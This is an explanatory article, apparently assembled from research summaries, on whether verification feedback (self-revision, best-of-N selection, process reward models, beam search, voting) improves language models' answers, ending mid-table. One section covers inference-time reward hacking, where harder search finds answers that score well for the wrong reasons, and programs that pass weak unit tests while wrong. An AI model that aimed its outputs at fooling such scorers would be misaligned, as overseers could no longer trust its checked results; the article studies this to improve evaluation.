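# Does verification feedback improve language models' answers to complex problems, and when does it make them worse?

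## What is verification feedback, and how can it change an answer?

A large language model is a program that writes text, and its answers to hard problems are often wrong. One common remedy is to check the answer and act on the result. The checker may be the same model, a second model or an ordinary program, and it may return a verdict, a score or a written critique. That output counts as verification feedback when it changes the final answer.

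In *Physics Reasoner*, a conference paper on college physics problems, Pang, Hong and colleagues (2025) call self-improvement through such feedback "widely accepted". But they add that on "complex problems like physics problems", general methods "often perform poorly and may even have adverse effects", and can lead a model into incorrect reasoning. They cite no source for this claim but support it with their own experiment, which compares two generic revision methods with their physics checklists.

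The "widely accepted" half, that verification benefits reasoning, also has weaker support than the phrase suggests. Pang and colleagues cite *A Closer Look at the Self-Verification Abilities of Large Language Models* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper with three of the same authors. Hong and colleagues showed models 4,640 single reasoning steps, half of them fallacious, and asked whether each was correct. Most models scored between 60% and 80%, where guessing would score 50%, and the best, GPT-4, scored 87.7%. Those models date from 2023, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones, but they are odd evidence to cite for the view that checking helps.

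### Answers and verifiers

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At zero, the software picks the most probable token, while at higher settings the same question can produce different answers on different runs. For problems with several steps, the prompt usually has the model write out its reasoning before the result, which is called "chain of thought". An early mistake stays in the text, and the rest of the answer builds on it. Single-attempt accuracy is the share of problems the model gets right with one such answer and no checking.

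A verifier is anything that judges an answer or a step. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) uses the word only for evaluators with guarantees, such as formal proof checkers, and calls the others judges. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) uses it for all of them, which is more convenient for comparing methods. The survey covers hand-written rules, trained models that output a score, models that write a critique, and symbolic tools. Hand-written rules can be brittle. For example, a rule that compares text may reject "120 minutes" when the reference answer is "2 hours".

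Verifiers also differ in what they score. An outcome reward model is trained to give one score to a whole solution, while a process reward model scores each step. Either can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false alarm).

### One physics problem, several uses of feedback

Pang and colleagues illustrate their method with a problem. Two concentric spherical shells, with radii of 10 cm and 15 cm, carry charges of 4.00 × 10⁻⁸ and 2.00 × 10⁻⁸ coulombs. What is the electric field 12 cm from the centre?

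That point lies outside the inner shell and inside the outer one. Outside a charged shell, the field is kq/r², where k is Coulomb's constant, q the charge and r the distance from the centre. A uniformly charged shell produces no field inside itself, so only the inner shell's charge matters, and the field is about 25,000 newtons per coulomb. The wrong solution in the paper applies kq/r² to the outer shell as well. With these charges, that mistake gives the outer shell a field of 12,500, and a model that adds the two fields will answer 37,500.

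One use of feedback is to rerank several answers. Suppose the model attempts the shells problem five times and gets 37,500 three times and the correct answer, 25,000, twice. In best-of-N selection, a verifier scores all N answers and the top scorer becomes the final answer, so the final answer is right if one of the two correct solutions scores highest. A majority vote uses no verifier and keeps the most frequent result, which in this case is wrong. Some papers report oracle selection, which counts a problem as solved if any of the N answers is right, as it would be here. Oracle selection requires knowing the answer already, so it is only an upper bound, and papers that label it "best of N" can mislead a quick reader. A related quantity, the generation-verification gap, measures how much accuracy a model gains when it uses its own judgments to filter or reweight its answers.

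Revision can produce a new answer, whereas reranking can only return one that the model has already written. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, divide revision into an initial answer, feedback on that answer, and a refinement stage in which the model rewrites the answer using the feedback. A critique pointing out that the 12 cm point is inside the outer shell could lead the model to change 37,500 to 25,000. But a model that has correctly left out the outer shell, and is then wrongly told that a charge is missing, will end up with a wrong answer if it complies and adds 12,500. The same false alarm might do no harm in best-of-N selection, because the other correct sample could still be chosen, whereas revision overwrites the original answer.

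Guided generation applies the verifier before the answer is finished. Once the model has computed the inner shell's field, it might draft two continuations, one that sets the outer field to zero and one that uses kq/r². A process reward model scores both partial solutions, and the software continues the higher-scoring one.

A recent variant interrupts the model instead. In *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026), a program extracts and checks each mathematical claim as the model finishes writing it. If a check fails, the software stops the model, discards everything after the faulty step, and appends a short correction giving the mismatched values of the two sides. The model has to work out the derivation itself. The software can do this at most three times per question. A check on calculation alone would miss the shells error, where the formula does not apply but the arithmetic is correct (k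 times the outer charge over r² is 12,500).

Pang and colleagues list a fourth use, training, in which the feedback adjusts the model's weights (its learned parameters) and so affects its answers to later problems too. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, distinguish this from methods in which a verifier only selects the current output. They class those methods as test-time scaling, meaning extra computation on a question while the weights stay frozen.

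### Where the information comes from

Generic feedback comes from instructions that are the same for every subject, such as "check your answer for mistakes". Domain-specific feedback uses knowledge or tools from the subject itself. The checklists in *Physics Reasoner* cover, among other things, whether the variables are in SI units, whether the solution confuses vectors with scalars, and whether the formulas are appropriate. On the shells problem, a unit check would catch a distance left in centimetres but not the outer-shell error, because the units there are correct. To catch that error, the verifier needs to know that kq/r² holds only outside the shell.

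Feedback also differs in where it comes from. In self-revision, a model criticises and rewrites its own answer with no outside information. Kamoi and colleagues call this intrinsic self-correction and require the same model and the same information at every stage. External feedback adds information from outside the model, such as a test result, a tool's output or a reference solution.

Domain-specific feedback can still depend on the model's own judgment. People wrote the physics checklists, but the model decides whether its solution passes. If such a checklist beats a generic prompt, the gain may come as much from the physics it contains as from better error detection. Kamoi and colleagues therefore want the first attempt to have, as far as possible, the same information as the revision stage. Otherwise, the revision is compared with a needlessly weak first answer.

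### The arithmetic of one revision

Whatever the feedback contains, its net effect on a set of problems depends on three numbers. Let a be the initial accuracy. Let r be the right-to-wrong rate, the share of initially right answers that are wrong after revision, and w the wrong-to-right rate, the share of initially wrong answers that are right after it. Then

new accuracy = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)w

The first term is the share of answers that start right and stay right, and the second is the share that revision corrects. Subtracting the initial accuracy a gives the change in accuracy, (1 − a)w − ar, which is positive only if w/r exceeds a/(1 − a).

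Suppose revision spoils 10% of right answers (r = 0.1) and repairs 30% of wrong ones (w = 0.3). If the initial accuracy is 0.4, revision raises it to 0.36 + 0.18 = 0.54. If the initial accuracy is 0.8, revision lowers it to 0.72 + 0.06 = 0.78, because there are four times as many right answers as wrong ones and the repair rate is only three times the spoiling rate.

| Initial accuracy a | w/r needed to break even | Accuracy after revision if r = 0.1, w = 0.3 |
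|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 0.78 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.84 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 0.87 |

*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives the same identity and points out that when initial accuracy is high, spoiling even a small share of right answers can lower it. At an initial accuracy of 0.95, a procedure that spoils more than one right answer in 19 reduces accuracy even if it repairs every wrong one.

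*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tracked self-revision in 29 open-weight models. On grade-school arithmetic problems, Llama-3.1-8B started with 230 of 1,319 answers right. Revision spoiled 19.1% of the right answers (44) but repaired 35.0% of the wrong ones (381), and accuracy rose by 25.5 points. On yes/no reading questions, the larger Llama-3.1-70B also repaired 35.0% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4% of its right ones, yet its accuracy fell by 1.1 points. About 89% of its answers were right to begin with, so accuracy would have risen only if the repair rate had been more than eight times the spoiling rate, and it was a little over six times.

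A stronger model may still fall short of break-even. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, Tang and Lin (2026) asked five models 1,989 yes/no questions from medicine, science and law, then told each model that a specialist assistant had given the opposite answer, without giving reasons. All five fell short of break-even and lost between 1.9 and 16.1 points. In a smaller run with four newer models, only Claude Opus 4.8 did better than break-even. Yes/no questions are also lenient, since any change to a wrong answer makes it right. On a numerical physics problem, a model can replace one wrong answer with another, such as 37,500 with 12,500.

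The formula is exact for answers already scored, but its rates may not hold elsewhere because they depend on details of the set-up, such as the problems, the prompt and the source of the feedback. When Reitich gave Llama 3.2 a Mistral model's worked solutions to 500 arithmetic problems, Llama's accuracy fell from 0.838 to 0.674. With the roles swapped, Mistral's accuracy rose from 0.346 to 0.852, and the right-to-wrong rate dropped from 27.2% to 5.8%. The rates may also change after one revision, so first-round rates may not predict the results of later rounds.

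Readers also cannot recover the rates from before-and-after totals. In 2024 Huang and colleagues reported that GPT-4's score on 200 arithmetic problems fell from 191 to 183 after one self-revision. Reitich shows that those totals are consistent with anything from no repairs and eight spoiled answers to nine repairs and 17 spoiled answers. Papers also use different denominators. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) divides both repairs and spoiled answers by the total number of answers, so its flip rates are not r and w. Its method also revises many samples and then takes a vote, and a net loss among the individual samples need not lower the vote's accuracy.

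### Comparing methods at equal cost

A gain over the initial answer does not show that the feedback helped, because checking takes extra computation, which can raise accuracy without any feedback. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) uses the example of Self-Refine, in which a model criticises its answer and rewrites it. Three rounds take seven calls to the model, one for the initial answer and two for each round. The fair comparison is with a majority vote over seven independent attempts or, more exactly, over as many attempts as can be generated with the same number of tokens.

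Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, compared voting with more elaborate strategies on models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation, under a cap of 20 queries or 10,000 tokens per question. Voting often won. Mirzaei ran a similar comparison with confidence intervals, using two mathematics benchmarks and small models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Mirzaei used a pool of 16 answers per question to plot voting accuracy against tokens generated, then compared each method with voting at the same number of tokens, including those used for critiques and checks. In 36 comparisons, no method was reliably better than voting, and ten were reliably worse. In all ten, the model was inspecting its own output. The experiment did not test frontier models, so its results should not be generalized to them.

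Token counts don't measure every resource a method uses. Wang and colleagues also consider the number of queries and the price. Waiting time is a separate measure, because independent attempts can run at the same time, while each revision has to wait for the one before.

The baseline also needs care. In *Batch-of-Thought* (2026), voting over just three samples roughly tripled the cost and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Reliable gains from voting often take 10 to 40 samples. Even then, voting amplifies whatever the model tends to say. In the simple case that Wang and colleagues analyse, more votes push the chance of a correct majority towards certainty if each attempt is right more than half the time, and towards zero if it is right less than half the time. If the model tends to answer 37,500 in three attempts out of five, more sampling makes that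 answer more likely to win.

Some revision methods beat voting with similar compute. *CoRefine* (2026) uses the model's confidence to decide when to stop refining. On HMMT25, a set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek-8B scored 11.7 points higher with this method than with a 20-sample majority vote on a nearly identical token budget.

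## Does a verifier help to choose among several answers, or among partial solutions?

A verifier that only selects can reject a correct answer or a promising partial solution, but it can't make a correct answer wrong by rewriting it. Selecting among finished answers has generally worked better than selecting among partial solutions, which usually takes more compute and, with a poor scorer, has left accuracy below that of a single attempt.

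### Choosing among finished answers

Best-of-N selection keeps the answer with the highest score. A process reward model scores each step, so the software must first reduce these scores to one per answer. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, compared six ways of doing this on 23 sets of mathematics problems, with eight samples per problem. The last step's score, the lowest score, the average and the product gave about 72% to 73% accuracy. The sum, which favours long solutions, gave 68%, and the maximum, which ignores every step but the highest-scoring one, gave 69%.

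In an early example of the method, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) published GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems, and trained verifiers to judge whether a finished solution was correct. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) report in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* that choosing the top-ranked candidate helped about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size. A separately trained verifier also helped a small model, the 1.3-billion-parameter one in *TinyGSM* (2023), raising its GSM8K score from 68.2% to 81.5%.

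In 2023 Lightman and colleagues moved from judging whole solutions to judging steps. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains 800,000 human judgements of single steps in solutions to problems from MATH, a harder benchmark than GSM8K, and many later process reward models were trained on it. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) reports a finding by Brown and colleagues (2024) that the share of tasks with at least one right answer among N samples rises predictably as N grows by several orders of magnitude. That share assumes oracle selection, which always picks a right answer if there is one. In practice, the right answer still has to be identified, and Stroebl and colleagues cite the same work for the finding that ranking samples with a scorer does not keep pace with the number of samples.

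Recent scorers still give sizeable gains over a single attempt in mathematics. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, sampled between 8 and 128 answers from each of six models on 500 MATH problems and averaged the results over the different sample sizes. Single attempts were right 64.4% of the time on average. Selection with their own scorer raised this to 74.4%, and selection with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, an existing scorer trained on far more step labels, raised it to 74.1%. Weaker models gained more. With the first scorer, Llama 3 70B rose from 43.6% to 61.2%, while Qwen3-8B rose from 79.2% to 83.3%. Selection lowered accuracy in one case, where a scorer trained only on a fifth of PRM800K reduced DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B from 51.6% to 46.0%. The same scorer helped the other five models.

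A majority vote over the same samples needs no verifier, so it is a stricter baseline than a single attempt. With eight samples from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, Cinquin and colleagues report that the vote scored 71.4% and the best form of best-of-8 scored 72.7%. An oracle that picked a correct answer whenever the samples included one would have scored 79.8%. The verifier's 1.3-point advantage over the vote was statistically significant, but it closed only about 15% of the gap between the vote and the oracle. In most cases where the model had found the answer but the vote missed it, the verifier missed it too.

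Combining verifiers may narrow that gap further. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) presents Weaver, which merges the scores of several imperfect verifiers. For 8-billion-parameter models on college-level questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, fitted curves extrapolated to unlimited samples level off at 84% for Weaver, 72% for a majority vote and 99% for oracle selection. On a harder version of the benchmark, the fitted limit was slightly lower for Weaver (69%) than for a naive ensemble of verifiers (72%), so the method of combining them does not always matter. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that verifiers that write a critique before scoring are slower but typically select better than verifiers that output only a number, when both build on the same model.

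Scoring answers also takes compute that could be used to generate more of them. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a generator with 1.5 billion parameters and a process reward model with 7 billion. One method weighted each answer's vote by its score from the reward model. They estimated that a weighted vote over five answers used slightly more compute than a plain vote over 25. In that comparison, the weighted vote was more accurate only on MATH, the source of the reward model's training problems, where it scored 78.0% against 76.5%. The two tied on Olympiad mathematics, and the plain vote won by 1.9 points on science questions, 3.4 on commonsense questions and 4.6 on logic puzzles. The weighted vote would compare better if the reward model were small and the generator large.

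### Why false positives cap accuracy

Some verifiers return only a verdict, and the software keeps sampling until one answer passes. Let p be the probability that an attempt is right, t the probability that the verifier accepts a right answer, and f the probability that it accepts a wrong one. On each draw, the software returns a right answer with probability pt and a wrong answer with probability (1 − p)f. Otherwise it draws again, which has probability q = 1 − pt − (1 − p)f. The right answer may come on the first draw, or after one rejection, or after two, and so on. Adding up these cases gives

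accuracy = pt(1 + q + q² + …) = pt/(1 − q) = pt/(pt + (1 − p)f)

Drawing more samples makes the verifier more likely to accept at least one, but it doesn't make an accepted answer more likely to be right. If the verifier accepts 90% of right answers (t = 0.9) and 10% of wrong ones (f = 0.1), and the model is right 30% of the time, then 79% of accepted answers are right (0.27/0.34). If the model is right only 5% of the time, that share falls to 32% (0.045/0.14).

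Put more simply, checking multiplies the odds of a right answer, p/(1 − p), by t/f. The verifier affects accuracy only through this ratio. A verifier that rejects more than half of all right answers can therefore give higher accuracy than one that accepts more of them, if it accepts a small enough share of wrong answers and there is enough compute to sample the extra answers needed.

| p | Accuracy if t = 0.9, f = 0.1 | Average draws | Accuracy if t = 0.45, f = 0.01 | Average draws |
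|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.32 | 7 | 0.70 | 31 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 6 | 0.83 | 19 |
| 0.30 | 0.79 | 3 | 0.95 | 7 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 2 | 0.98 | 4 |

When a verifier wrongly rejects a correct answer, the model only has to generate another. A formal proof checker never accepts an invalid proof (f = 0), so the ceiling on accuracy disappears as long as the model sometimes finds a valid one.

The value of f depends on the mistake. An arithmetic check accepts the outer-shell mistake as often as the right solution, so for that mistake t/f is 1 and selecting with the check doesn't help. But a program can lower f for the mistakes it detects. In *T1*, Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) found that a 1-billion-parameter Llama model got much worse at checking sums of three-digit numbers as the sums grew longer, and that letting it write and run code prevented most of this decline. Their method discards every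 candidate that fails a code check, then ranks the rest with a reward model. With this method, the 1-billion-parameter model outperformed an 8-billion-parameter one on MATH.

The formula for the ceiling assumes that the software returns one accepted answer. If the software instead collects many accepted answers and takes a vote, it can exceed the ceiling, because the right answer only has to be more common than any single wrong one. In the example with p = 0.3, about 79% of accepted answers are right, so a large vote would almost always succeed. Even with p = 0.05, the vote succeeds if the wrong answers are scattered, but it fails if the model keeps making the same mistake. Voting works for numerical answers but is much less useful for computer programs, because two correct programs are rarely identical.

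### Unit tests as imperfect verifiers

Stroebl and colleagues measured the effect of false positives in programming tasks. HumanEval and MBPP are collections of short tasks with unit tests, which run a program on fixed inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. Extended versions of both collections add many more tests. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as the verifier and counted a program as a false positive if it passed them but failed the extended tests. They used at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. In one task, the program had to return only the positive numbers in a list. One false positive converted decimals to whole numbers first, but passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

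Weaker models' programs were more often wrong even after passing the tests. GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt was higher than the accuracy of several models' accepted programs, so those models could not have matched it with any number of samples. Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write fragile code. The formula predicts a gap in the same direction without that explanation, because if f is the same for every model, a lower p still means lower accuracy among accepted answers. Most of the gap came from tasks with poor tests.

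The paper also plots reward, rather than accuracy, in curves that rise and then fall as the number of attempts grows. A correct program earns 1 point, a false positive loses between 0 and 8 points, and a task on which no program passes earns nothing. When false positives carry no penalty, further attempts cannot lower the reward. When they do carry one, the curves eventually fall because the tasks left after several rejections are mostly hard ones, on which a program that passes is more likely to be a false positive.

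A simplified model in the paper illustrates the mechanism, using values observed for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. It assumes that 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% chance of success per attempt, and 42% are hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. After one rejection, the probability that the task is hard rises from 42% to 83%, and after two it is 97%. On a hard task, only 37% of accepted programs are correct (0.13/(0.13 + 0.87 × 0.25)). If the penalty for a false positive equals the reward for a correct program, the third attempt therefore loses more than it gains on average. In the actual data, when the penalty was four times the reward, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models tested, and at high enough penalties it was zero.

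The ceiling formula can mislead when it is applied to average accuracy instead of problem by problem. In the simplified model, Llama's average single-attempt accuracy is 56%, and putting that into the formula gives a ceiling of 84%. But the ceiling is 96% on easy tasks and 37% on hard ones, which averages to 72%.

Stroebl and colleagues evaluated models from 2024 and earlier with human-written tests. They assume that the tests never reject a correct program, which would be optimistic for tests written by a model. They also don't determine how much harm a false positive realistically does, and the best number of attempts depends heavily on this.

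### When the highest score belongs to a wrong answer

With a graded score, drawing more samples can lower accuracy even if false positives carry no extra penalty. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are right, 69% are wrong and score below any right answer, and the remaining 1% are wrong but score above all the others. Best-of-N then succeeds if the pool contains at least one right answer and none of the high-scoring wrong ones, which has probability 0.99ᴺ − 0.69ᴺ. Accuracy is 30% with one sample, 79% with five and 88% with ten. With 100 samples it falls to 37%, because the pool then has about a 63% chance of containing a high-scoring wrong answer, which is always selected if present.

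When software searches harder for a high verifier score, it finds more answers that score well for the wrong reasons, a problem called over-optimisation. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that, for a broad class of selection methods including best-of-N, true quality inevitably rises and then falls as the search intensifies. The paper proposes hedging, which means tuning how strongly selection follows the score instead of always maximising it.

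Dalal and colleagues try to calculate how large the pool can usefully get. In their model, one candidate is right and n − 1 are wrong. The right one is better by a margin Δ on average, and the scorer adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every score. The highest of n − 1 noisy scores lies above their average by roughly σ√(2 ln(n − 1)). The wrong candidates benefit from this because there are many of them, while the right candidate gets a single draw. Setting the bonus equal to Δ gives the largest useful pool:

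n = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²)

If the margin equals the noise, the formula allows between two and three candidates. It allows eight if the margin is twice the noise and 91 if the margin is three times the noise, so a modest improvement in the scorer makes it possible to search many more candidates.

However, the formula supports the claim that search does damage less strongly than it seems to. In this model, the right candidate is more likely to score highest than any single wrong candidate, so the top scorer is right more often than a random member of the pool, whatever the pool's size. Even past the threshold, where the best wrong score is expected to beat the right one, selection is therefore no worse than taking one sample. It becomes worse only if the scorer systematically scores some kinds of wrong answer too highly, as in the example with the 1%.

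### Choosing among partial solutions

Scoring only finished answers wastes computation on solutions that went wrong in the first line. It also fails when the model almost never produces a correct solution. Guided generation tries to fix both problems by scoring partial solutions as the model writes them.

Tree-of-thoughts search, which Yao and colleagues introduced in 2023, treats a solution as a path through a tree whose branching points are partial solutions. The model proposes several next steps, and a scorer, which in the original method is the language model itself, judges how promising each resulting partial solution is. The software extends the most promising one and repeats the process. If a branch starts to look bad, the software can return to an earlier one. On the shells problem, a search that had followed the branch with 12,500 for the outer shell could still go back to the branch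 with zero.

Beam search is simpler and does not backtrack. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) uses a version in which the model writes K candidate first steps. A verifier scores them, and the software keeps the best b and deletes the rest. The model then writes K/b continuations of each partial solution that was kept, which makes K candidates again, and the cycle repeats until all b solutions are complete. With K = 8 and b = 2, for example, the software keeps two partial solutions and the model writes four continuations of each.

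Verification is harder in beam search than in best-of-N because the verifier has to judge partial solutions at every step, before the outcome is visible. If it rates the 12,500 branch above the zero branch and the beam has room for only one, the right path is dropped and no later score can restore it. In best-of-N, the complete right solution would still be in the pool. The risk of losing every right path also grows with each cut. If at least one survives each cut with probability 0.95 and the cuts are independent, the chance that one survives eight cuts is 0.95⁸, or 66%.

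Yu and colleagues looked for such losses directly, using two 7-billion-parameter models on GSM8K and MATH. They guided search with either process reward models or value models, which estimate the chance of reaching a right answer from a partial solution. They measured coverage, another name for oracle selection. With a single completed solution, search was well ahead of plain sampling, by over 20 points in some cases, but its lead shrank as the number of solutions grew. On MATH, plain sampling overtook search guided by the value model at four solutions and was about 20 points ahead at 32. The comparison favored search, because search generated eight candidates for every path it kept and plain sampling had no such allowance.

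To find out why searches failed, the researchers completed each discarded partial solution many times and checked whether any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of failed searches with the value model, the language model had written at least one viable partial solution, but the verifier had discarded all the viable ones at some step. The losses were worst on hard problems, where viable partial solutions are rare and search should be most useful. Choosing which partial solutions to keep partly at random, with better odds for higher scores, reduced the number of these errors. However, these results measure coverage, which is an upper bound on accuracy, so they don't show which method would have given the better final answer.

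### Search compared with whole-answer selection

Cinquin and colleagues compared the accuracy of final answers. The best form of beam search reached 71.9%, against 72.7% for best-of-8. The difference was not statistically significant, but beam search generated considerably more tokens. Monte Carlo tree search, which completes each promising path and uses the scores of the finished solutions to decide where to look next, reached 71.2%. Best-first search, which always extends the partial solution with the highest score, reached 46.0%. Search may have failed to beat best-of-8 because it relies on early scores, which are less reliable and which best-of-N can ignore. The correlation between the score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but about 0.37 ten steps earlier. The study covers one model and one scorer.

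Fadeeva and colleagues estimate total compute, including the scorer's, for the same 1.5-billion-parameter generator as before. Their results depend heavily on what the scorer predicts.

| Method | MATH (%) | Science questions (%) | Average of five benchmarks (%) | Compute (trillion operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 70.6 | 56.0 | 47.9 | 2 |
| Majority vote, 25 answers | 76.5 | 63.4 | 56.2 | 45 |
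| Weighted vote, 25 answers | 80.5 | 67.0 | 59.4 | 253 |
| Beam search, score for correct steps | 77.4 | 44.8 | 46.0 | 339 |
| Beam search, score for likely success | 80.1 | 64.8 | 58.7 | 211 |
| Random acceptance, then vote | 81.1 | 70.3 | 63.1 | 290 |

Beam search that scored each step for correctness used about 160 times the compute of a single attempt but was less accurate on average. Accuracy rose on MATH but fell on science, commonsense and logic problems. A correct step can score highly even if it makes no progress toward an answer, such as one that restates the problem. A scorer that predicted whether the solution would end in a right answer did much better, though still not quite as well as a weighted vote using similar compute.

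Discarding good paths caused only part of the damage. When Fadeeva and colleagues kept the same step-by-step search but took a vote among the surviving solutions, instead of returning the one with the top score, average accuracy rose from 46.0% to 57.0% with almost the same amount of computation. On the science questions it rose from 44.8% to 62.1%. The surviving solutions therefore often included right answers that didn't get the top score.

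The last row of the table is the paper's own method, which gave the best result for guided generation in this comparison. The model proposes a next step, and the software accepts it with a probability that depends on its scores for correctness and likely success. After a rejection, the model proposes another, up to five in all. The model builds five solutions separately, and a majority vote decides the final answer. A step with a mediocre score still has some chance of being accepted, so one bad judgement is less likely to eliminate a good solution. The method was 3.7 points more accurate than the weighted vote over 25 answers, but used somewhat more compute. When it relied less on the scores, it matched the weighted vote's accuracy with about a quarter less compute. However, it requires training a second scorer on many sampled continuations.

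Gan and colleagues used the same scorers to choose among finished answers and among partial solutions, and the second task proved harder. On MATH problems, single attempts by Qwen3-1.7B were right 65.8% of the time. A scorer trained on a fifth of PRM800K raised this to 76.0% when it chose among finished answers. When it guided a beam search with the same model, accuracy was between 59.8% and 62.3%, which is worse than single attempts. Their improved scorer raised accuracy to 78.3% when it chose among finished answers and to between 76.0% and 79.8% when it guided a beam search. With a good enough scorer, beam search can therefore be roughly as accurate as choosing among finished answers.

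The same contrast between scorers appears outside mathematics. Dalal and colleagues ran beam search with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions from ten subjects, including science, medicine and logic. One scorer was perplexity, which takes little compute and measures how predictable a text is to the model that wrote it. With this scorer, a beam of width 4 didn't help Qwen, and Mistral did 3.9 points worse and Llama 5.4 points worse, probably because a wrong step can be fluent. With a process reward model as the scorer instead, all three models improved, by 3.4 to 8.9 points. These gains are relative to a single attempt, while a beam of width 4 produces 16 candidates per step. The results show that the scorer matters, but not that search is a better use of the compute than generating 16 complete answers.

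### Unfamiliar questions and unfamiliar steps

Process reward models are trained on a narrow range of material and judge less accurately outside it. Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning*, distinguish two causes. The questions may be unfamiliar, as when a reward model trained on GSM8K and MATH meets Olympiad problems, or the steps may be unfamiliar because a different language model wrote them than wrote the training solutions. On a puzzle about five numbers and their pairwise sums, GPT-4o analysed and calculated, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model set up equations, and a 1.5-billion-parameter one tried out cases. A reward model trained on only one of these styles may misjudge the others.

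One study measured how well scorers find the first mistake in a solution. It used an F1 score that combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on sound ones, so a scorer has to do well on both to get a high value. Skywork-PRM-7B scored 70.8 on GSM8K, 53.6 on MATH, 22.9 on OlympiadBench and 21.0 on Omni-MATH, another set of very hard problems. Unfamiliarity explains only part of this drop, because the later sets are also harder. GPT-4o, which had no special training as a step scorer, fell from 79.2 on GSM8K to 53.5 on Omni-MATH, but the specialised Skywork-PRM-7B lost nearly twice as many points.

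Yu and colleagues came closer to separating the two effects. They trained models and verifiers on MATH problems of every difficulty level except one, then compared their results on the missing level with those of models trained on all levels. On the hardest level, search guided by the value model trailed plain sampling by 24 points after full training and by 33 points when that level was left out. With the process reward model, the gaps were 38 and 39 points, so unfamiliarity made little difference. All of these problems come from one mathematics benchmark, and switching to a different subject, such as physics, is a bigger change than leaving out a difficulty level.

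Unfamiliar steps may explain the loss that Gan and colleagues observed with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Reasoning models often make a mistake and then correct it. The people who labelled PRM800K stopped at the first error in each solution, so a scorer trained on those labels has no examples of recovery to learn from. At each step, Gan and colleagues' scorer estimates the probability that a solution that is correct so far goes wrong and the probability that an incorrect one is corrected. Selection with this scorer raised the model's accuracy from 51.6% to 63.3%. However, most of that improvement may come from the additional training on final outcomes, since a scorer trained on outcomes alone reached 62.4%.

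That outcome-trained scorer also shows that a verifier can be worse at finding mistakes but better at choosing among finished answers. Its F1 score for locating the first error was 37.6, against 56.6 for the scorer trained on step labels, but the answers it chose had an average accuracy of 73.9%, against 69.1%. A scorer with a low F1 on unfamiliar problems may therefore still choose well, so it is worth testing on the selection task itself.

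Showing the scorer relevant examples helps to some extent. Zhu and colleagues used software to retrieve similar questions and similar steps with known labels, and placed them before the step to be judged. This raised the average F1 over the four benchmarks from 59.9 to 65.8, with most of the gain coming from the similar questions. On Omni-MATH the score rose from 50.9 to 57.3, still well below the same scorer's 74.6 on GSM8K.

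## Can a model improve its answer by criticising and rewriting it alone?

In experiments from 2023, self-revision usually lowered accuracy on reasoning problems. Newer models gain from it more often, especially when the answer is easy to check, but the experiments with the largest gains don't compare self-revision with other uses of the same amount of computation.

### Self-Refine

Madaan and colleagues introduced the best-known method, Self-Refine, in 2023. The model critiques its answer and rewrites it, repeating both steps until the critique identifies nothing left to fix or the software reaches a round limit. The model needs no extra training.

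With GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the final outputs scored 5 to 40 percentage points above the first drafts, depending on the task. The large gains came on tasks where quality is a matter of style or preference, such as dialogue replies, and on tasks with a stated requirement, such as including certain words. Accuracy barely changed on grade-school mathematics. Finding a mistake in a calculation usually means redoing it correctly, which is harder than rereading a draft to spot a missing word.

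Task-specific information in the feedback prompt can inflate Self-Refine's results. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) therefore uses generic feedback prompts when it runs Self-Refine as a baseline, with up to ten rounds.

### The 2023 tests on reasoning problems

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known test of self-revision on reasoning. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and then answered again with access to the review. The questions came from GSM8K and from CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. GPT-3.5 answered the full sets, and the other models answered 200 questions from each. GPT-4's fall from 191 to 183 correct answers, mentioned earlier, comes from this paper.

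| Model | Questions | First answer (%) | After one revision (%) | After two (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
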